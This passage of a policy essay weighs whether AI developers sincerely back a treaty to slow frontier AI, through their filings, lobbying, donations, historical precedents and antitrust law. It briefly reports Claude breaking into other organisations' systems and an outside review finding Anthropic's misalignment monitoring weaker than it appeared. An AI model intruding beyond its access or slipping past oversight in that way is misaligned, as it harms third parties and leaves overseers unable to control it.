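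The other developers had never made such strict commitments. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first. OpenAI kept the right to judge which project that was, and has never invoked the clause. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said the same year that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies have made their safeguards depend partly on their competitors, which is an argument for common binding rules, whether or not the companies intend it as one.

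### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale in late October. Investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in its prospectus, so the filing is a useful check on what executives say elsewhere. The law also gives lawyers a reason to list every conceivable danger, because a company can get into trouble for leaving one out. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Because of this legal incentive, the mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than it looks.

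By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the strategy passages told investors that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but that the rest of its pacing plan had to apply across the industry. They also presented "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business and said that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. This matches what Amodei had told the public about needing others to join, but the filing emphasized self-improving AI as something the company could not miss, whereas his essay had presented it as a reason to slow down.

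Anthropic's finances explain why it would resist pausing alone. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, and since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, or about six at the third quarter's $16.8 billion. If Anthropic alone stopped improving its models, customers would soon leave for newer ones while the bills kept coming. If every developer stopped, customers would have no newer models to switch to, and Anthropic could use the chips to run the models it already had. Because Anthropic could survive a joint pause but would be ruined by a lone one, its finances do not show that its request for joint action is insincere. They also indicate how much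 it would lose if a joint pause broke down.

Anthropic cannot blame its shareholders if it fails to slow down, because its founders together control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders went slightly beyond the prospectus a month later, when the company delayed its own training. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. If safety was the real reason, the decision was expensive, but a company may put off a share sale for many reasons.

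Anthropic has been less consistent with lawmakers. It wrote to Congress that Claude's break-ins at other organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of "misaligned goals", and later retreated from this claim. Around the same time, Amodei cited OpenAI's similar incident to argue that the whole industry should slow down. After the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it hard to accept any agreement that might make it lose first place.

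### What the scorecards measure

Several organisations grade developers on safety, and campaigners sometimes cite the grades as though they measured support for slowing down. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence on each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing a catastrophe, and gives letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to control superintelligence.

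The grades are useful for comparing companies' safety practices, but they are weak evidence of whether a company supports a treaty, because a developer could raise its grade with better tests and clearer policies while opposing any limit on its work. That edition also came before the promises of September 2026. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so a sceptic might suspect it of marking harshly, though the outside panel is some protection against this.

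METR examines particular claims instead of giving letter grades. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to METR, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. xAI did not take part. The pilot shows that four rivals can accept the same inspector at the same time, which a joint slowdown would require. However, the companies agreed only to be assessed and did not commit to stopping anything if the results were bad.

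METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks and repeatedly found them less well supported than they appeared. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, poorly designed staff survey. METR later compared the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

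The most important review, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared on 20 October. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Mowshowitz's summary is that METR doubted the method but agreed about the risk. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it seemed.

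This kind of reassurance becomes less reliable as models improve, and two weeks later METR reported that they were improving twice as fast as before. The review weakens the case for the main alternative to a treaty, which is trusting careful companies to notice danger in time and stop by themselves. It contains nothing about whether Anthropic wants a treaty.

### How the developers compare

The table applies the five questions to the three developers whose leaders have said most.

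| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and dated? | The training delay and 14-day wait, yes; the offer to pause, no | The evaluator agreements, yes; limits on superintelligence, no | No |
| Costly to an insincere company? | METR's access and the training delay | Partly, because evaluators see less | Little so far |
| Holds if rivals carry on? | Evaluators and delay, yes; pause, no | Evaluators only | No; Hassabis would pause if everyone did |
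| Same message to investors and lawmakers? | Mostly to investors, less so to lawmakers | Asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and warned against it in 2025 | No specific promise to compare |
| Can outsiders check? | Partly, with heavy redactions | Less | Only through the METR pilot |

Anthropic does best, though it has also made the most promises that it could break. ControlAI's prediction that little would change was too pessimistic about outsiders' access and, until the end of November, about right on speed. Meta and xAI have said so little that there is hardly anything to test, and DeepSeek has promised nothing. The next check on Anthropic will come soon. METR's staff are in a position to notice if the main training run starts before January, or if researchers use a new model to build its successor within 14 days.

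Support for a treaty is easier to test than any of this, because a company could declare it without slowing down. Any of the three could publish the exact terms on which it would stop, or name a draft agreement it would accept. It would lose almost nothing if its rivals stayed silent, so competition does not explain why none has done so. In Anthropic's case, a simpler explanation is that Amodei considers a pause undesirable. He has said so, and outsiders have no reason to doubt him.

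## Should AI companies pay for treaty campaigns?

A developer that won't endorse a treaty text could still fund campaigns for a treaty. ControlAI's plan for a worldwide ban would cost $50 million a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much in less than seven hours. So far, developers have spent their political money on other things.

### Where the money goes now

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same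 months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Far more money went into the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which supports light federal rules, started in August 2025. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports the donations to Leading the Future, and Anthropic (2026) describes its own gifts to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network. The figure for Meta comes from Sludge (2026), and the figure for Dario Amodei comes from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

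| Who paid | For what | Amount | Declared aim or topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lobbying, July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | Export controls, children's safety online, data centres' electricity costs |
| OpenAI | Lobbying, July–September 2026 | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, antitrust protection for sharing information with rivals |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, February and July 2026 | $40 million | Public education and policy work on AI safeguards |
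| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PACs | $1 million | Electing candidates who want stricter rules |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" |
| Andreessen Horowitz (an investor in OpenAI) and its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million | The same |
| Meta | Its own super PACs, planned by February 2026 | $65 million | Electing its favoured candidates |

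None of these aims is an AI treaty, and Leading the Future's aim is nearly the opposite, since a treaty like MIRI's would deliberately constrain and delay AI development. In its July announcement, Anthropic asked for government power to block dangerous models and for tighter export controls to preserve American leadership, but did not mention an international agreement.

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its $40 million to influence elections. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reports that the nonprofit also supports two political committees that give to candidates. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because Public First Action can spend Anthropic's money on education and send other donors' money to the committees.

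By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. But $47 million of that went to other committees, so it is easy to count twice. After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Leading the Future's network had spent $54 million or more and that Public First's had spent over $63 million by Public First's own count. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is wrong about these two networks, though it is closer to the truth if one includes the companies' lobbying and the far larger sums that technology billionaires gave to the parties.

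No frontier developer has announced a grant to a group that campaigns for an AI treaty. A few cases come close. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but the money was for safety research, and he did not yet own an AI company. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to pay outside researchers to study and test models. Anthropic has also promised to work on verification, but through its own research institute.

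### What a tenth of a percent would buy

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a pace of $67.2 billion a year. A tenth of a percent of that annual figure is about $67 million. The table compares this amount with figures campaign groups have published about their own finances, except for MIRI's spending, which is a rough range for the years around 2020.

| Group | Published figure | $67 million as a multiple of it |
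|---|---|---|
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | $60,000, its only grant | About 1,100 |
| MIRI | Roughly $5–8 million a year | 8 to 13 |
| ControlAI | $50 million a year, proposed | 1.3 |
| ControlAI, larger plan | $500 million a year, proposed | 0.13 |
| Future of Life Institute | $665.8 million endowment in 2021 | 0.1 |

Suppose ControlAI's leaders are a hundred times too optimistic about their 10% chance of a ban, so a year on the $50 million budget buys a 0.1% chance. The cost per expected ban is then $50 million ÷ 0.001, or $50 billion. That is about an eighth of the $417 billion Anthropic has committed to renting chips and servers. Someone who believes the race could kill everyone should still consider that cheap.

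### Why a developer should pay

Competition may justify a developer's refusal to slow down alone, but it does not justify refusing to help pay for work on a treaty, because giving up a tenth of a percent of revenue would not let anyone overtake it. If the company sincerely wants a slowdown that only an agreement can provide, funding work on that agreement is one of the few useful things it can do while it keeps competing.

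Under this argument, a company has to pay only for what it says it wants. Amodei considers a pause undesirable, so he can consistently give nothing to ControlAI, which wants a permanent ban. But he wants coordination with China, and OpenAI's leaders want an international organisation that could make a slowdown possible. Their stated goals therefore give Anthropic and OpenAI reason to pay for verification research and for advocacy of an agreement on pacing.

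A gift would also be a signal, but $67 million would not mean much by itself, because a company that only wanted good publicity could easily afford it. The gift is more informative if the campaign could succeed, because a company that secretly hoped to escape limits would then be paying professionals to get them imposed. A company that thinks the campaign is certain to fail can give safely and collect the praise. Observers should therefore give the most credit for money that the company cannot take back, commits for several years, lets the recipient spend freely and gives to its critics. A one-year grant to a friendly group for an agreed project would show very little.

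### Why campaigners might refuse

The best argument for funding treaty campaigns is that they are small, but their size also means that a large donation could make them dependent on the donor. If MIRI had $8 million in other income and accepted $67 million from Anthropic, one developer would supply 89% of its budget. To keep Anthropic's share down to 10%, MIRI could accept no more than about $0.9 million. Under the same limit, Anthropic could fund only $5 million of ControlAI's $50 million plan. A careful campaign could therefore accept only a small part of what a developer could easily afford.

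A donor can quickly become important to a campaign group, as Anthropic did to Public First Action. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The July gift could have raised Anthropic's share from a quarter to as much as 40%. The group campaigns for safety standards, transparency and whistleblower protection, much as Anthropic does. They may simply agree, but an outsider cannot tell whether the group would be free to take a different position.

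Donors can influence a campaign without giving orders. A group that depended on Anthropic for salaries might never have published ControlAI's June attack on the company's vagueness, even though parts of it were fair. A funder could also slowly shift what a campaign asks for. Anthropic said its first gift to Public First Action was partly meant to sustain America's lead in AI. If treaty campaigners adopted that aim to please a donor, they would be asking China to sign an agreement designed to keep it behind.

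Some of this influence may already exist. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation once funded MIRI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were both early investors in Anthropic. Some advocates of a pause complain that donors who hold Anthropic shares have kept money from their cause. They offer no proof, and the Future of Life Institute's calls for a ban on superintelligence are some evidence against the claim. But the suspicion shows how hard it would be for a campaign to keep everyone's trust if it took a developer's money.

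Opponents would certainly use the gift against the campaign. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that critics already accuse Anthropic of supporting regulation to hinder its competitors, and that the July donation could reignite the company's feud with the White House. Chinese state media have called Amodei's slowdown proposal a bid for profit. A treaty needs both Trump and Xi to agree, and Anthropic may be the donor least likely to reassure either of them.

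The midterms give some idea of how voters regard AI money. Sledge's analysis of federal filings found that the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October. They had spent heavily in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the New York race of Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First supported Bores and outspent Leading the Future there by $15 million to $8 million, according to NDTV Profit, but he lost. Overall, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed were elected, but these races can't show whether its money helped or hurt them.

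Others object to all such funding. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats more than $180 million from developers, executives and investors as a single effort to buy influence, regardless of which network received it. On this view, a few donors drown out everyone else, even when the donors are right. A supporter of company funding could answer that the money would amplify a majority view, since most Americans tell pollsters they want limits on AI. However, those polls did not ask about a treaty's terms.

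Shareholders have the weakest objection. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, expressly lets corporations make charitable donations, and judges rarely second-guess a gift of a tenth of a percent of revenue. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and its founders control a majority of votes on ordinary matters. An investor could still complain, correctly, that the company was paying people to shrink its own business, but anyone who had read Amodei's essays should have expected that.

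### DuPont and the ozone treaty

The best precedent for a company supporting a treaty against its own product is DuPont's eventual support for limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The following year DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. It then spent about a decade opposing regulation, largely through an industry lobby. In September 1986 the lobby and DuPont came out in favor of an international limit on CFC production. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later.

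DuPont had good commercial reasons to switch. Environmentalists had sued to make the US government regulate CFCs, and US-only rules would have hurt DuPont but not its European competitors. DuPont's chemists were working on substitutes, which would be more expensive and would find few buyers as long as CFCs stayed legal. CFCs also accounted for only about 2% of the company's revenue.

DuPont had supported a cap on growth, but the treaty went further and required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman turned down three senators who asked the company to honour its 1975 promise. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, and DuPont announced that it would phase out production. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out.

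Self-interested support from the biggest producer therefore didn't ruin the treaty. Governments set the terms and kept the power to tighten them as the science improved. DuPont lobbied in its own name and through its trade association. It didn't pay environmental groups, and they remained free to ask for more than it wanted. The case is much better evidence for open lobbying than for funding campaigns.

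An AI developer also has less reason to follow DuPont's example. Frontier AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business, and nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence to sell. The threat that moved DuPont, a domestic law that would bind it but not its foreign rivals, might change a developer's mind. Bernie Sanders's bill poses that threat, and if a similar bill came close to passing, American developers would have a strong commercial reason to want a treaty.

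### What tobacco money did

Campaigners who distrust company money usually think of the tobacco industry. In January 1954, American tobacco companies announced in full-page advertisements that they would pay for research into smoking and health. Over the next four decades, their research council spent hundreds of millions of dollars and gave grants to respected scientists. Many of them did sound work, often on other possible causes of disease. The companies used the research to claim that it was still an open question whether smoking caused disease.

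In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured this bias in 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The study can't show whether the money changed authors' minds or the companies chose authors who already agreed with them, but a reader who trusted the industry-linked reviews would have been misled either way.

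The comparison with tobacco companies is unfair to AI companies in one respect. Tobacco companies paid for doubt about the danger of their product, whereas an AI developer that funded a treaty campaign would be paying for warnings. A closer case is Philip Morris International's 2017 pledge of about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new foundation for ending smoking. Although the foundation was legally independent and doctors shared its stated aim, its only donor was a cigarette company, and the World Health Organization said it would not work with the foundation and urged governments not to either.

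Treaty campaigners also need governments to work with them. AI developers do not yet have the tobacco industry's record of fraud, so officials might be more forgiving. The tobacco council's choice of topics is the more useful warning. A developer could fund excellent research on testing, incident reports and export controls and still draw attention away from whether anyone should build superintelligence.

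### What antitrust law allows

American law treats companies that jointly request a slowdown very differently from companies that agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements but automatically condemn some kinds, such as promises among rivals to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal pause agreement could fall into this category, because developers would be promising one another to stop making and releasing products.

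Safety might not be a defence if AI companies were sued under antitrust law for agreeing to a pause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by an independent auditor's tests. But the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause credible would also prove that the companies had an agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damages.

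Competitors who lobby the government together are much safer under antitrust law. The Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, protects them. In the Noerr case, railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and had secretly paid for material that seemed to come from independent citizens' groups. The Court disapproved of the deception but held that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act. Several AI companies could therefore jointly fund a treaty campaign, and the doctrine would probably protect them even if they hid their funding, though hiding it would be politically disastrous.

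The protection has limits that matter here:

- It does not cover a sham, meaning a petition whose real purpose is to harass a competitor through the process itself. In JD Supra's *California District Court Grants Motion To Dismiss Antitrust Counterclaims Against Telecommunications Companies*, a judge had to settle how to test for a sham before granting immunity.
- It does not cover a boycott meant to put pressure on the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. AI companies could not stop training together to force a treaty.
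- It may not cover private standards. In 1988 the Court refused to protect steel companies that had packed a private association's vote on the electrical code, even though many governments routinely adopted that code as law. Developers who agreed on pacing standards among themselves would face the same problem.
- Lower courts have differed on whether it covers petitions to foreign governments, which any treaty campaign would have to make.

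On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They point mainly to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They also cite the employees' July statement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

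The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself and do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So by their own account, paying for a treaty campaign would be lawful. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. They will also have trouble proving harm, since METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before.

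Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in the essay, writing that the government need not join safety talks between companies but should "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. However, OpenAI's lobbyists raised antitrust protection in Washington that same quarter. A waiver for talks might not cover an agreement to slow down.

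Felstead's cleanest remedy is a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Congress could pass such a law to carry out a treaty. Antitrust law gives developers another reason to pay for treaty advocacy, because they can legally ask for binding limits but might break the law by agreeing on limits privately.

### Ways to give without buying a campaign

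A developer has several ways to help that avoid some of these objections. The table compares them with a direct grant.

| Method | Campaigns stay independent? | Answers the charge of regulatory capture? | Keeps the funder from weakening the demand? | Acceptable to shareholders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant to a campaign | No, if it is a large share of income | No | Only if unrestricted and irrevocable | Probably |
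| Verification research | Yes | Partly, if the results are public | Partly | Yes |
| Pooled fund that hides who paid for what | Mostly | Partly | Yes, if donors cannot choose recipients | Probably |
| Gifts by employees | Mostly, if there are many donors | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Lobbying in the company's own name | Yes | No, but the interest is visible | Yes, since others can ask for more | Probably |

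Verification research is the easiest funding to defend. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their monitoring device in a few months. Ten engineers at a hypothetical $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million for a full year, less than a thirteenth of the $67 million. Anyone could use the resulting tools, whatever the treaty's terms. A developer might favour designs that place few demands on its own data centres, so outsiders should choose the projects. Chinese engineers would also have to be able to examine the results. However, better instruments would not persuade governments to sign a treaty, which is the work the campaigns are short of money for.

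A pooled fund could also pay for advocacy. Developers would commit money for perhaps five years, an independent board would choose the recipients, and nobody would tell a recipient which company had paid for its grant. If five companies contributed equally and one left in anger, each group would lose a fifth of its grant instead of all of it. Anthropic's proposals for regulation address the same danger of financial dependence on a developer. They would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and use an assignment system to stop companies from picking lenient ones, The Decoder reports. But every grant would still come from the AI industry, so campaigners would also need to cap the fund's share of their income. The fund would also face a collective action problem, since each company would benefit from a treaty whether or not it had contributed.

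Employees can donate without any corporate decision. Besides Amodei's $1 million, Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports another $2.15 million from several employees in one quarter. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives a combined total of a little over $2.2 million for Amodei and five colleagues, so the counts may overlap. Smaller gifts from more people would be better, because no single donor could threaten a campaign by leaving. If each of the 1,386 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" gave $1,000, they would raise about $1.4 million, 23 times the Coalition for a Baruch Plan's only grant. Staff who own shares in a developer still have an interest in its success, so employee donations only partly answer the capture charge.

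Employees can also influence what their bosses fund. In September Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that Leading the Future had become "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give it more money, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Reuters cites a report that he and his wife had pledged another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from inside the company. The Brockmans gave as private individuals, so their donations don't prove what OpenAI wants. But an executive who calls for common limits on AI could start by no longer paying people to oppose them, which would save money.

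Lobbying openly for a treaty would cost a developer less than any grant, and it is the method closest to what DuPont did. Anthropic already spends about $2 million a quarter on lobbying and would only have to add a treaty to the subjects it lobbies on. Campaigns would take no money from the company and could keep criticising it. The company could still be accused of self-interest, but legislators know how to discount what a company says on its own behalf. Lobbying would also be a better signal of support than a gift, because the company would be telling an administration that rejects "globalist regulation" something it does not want to hear. Lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due on 20 January, and anyone can check them to see whether a developer has listed an AI treaty.
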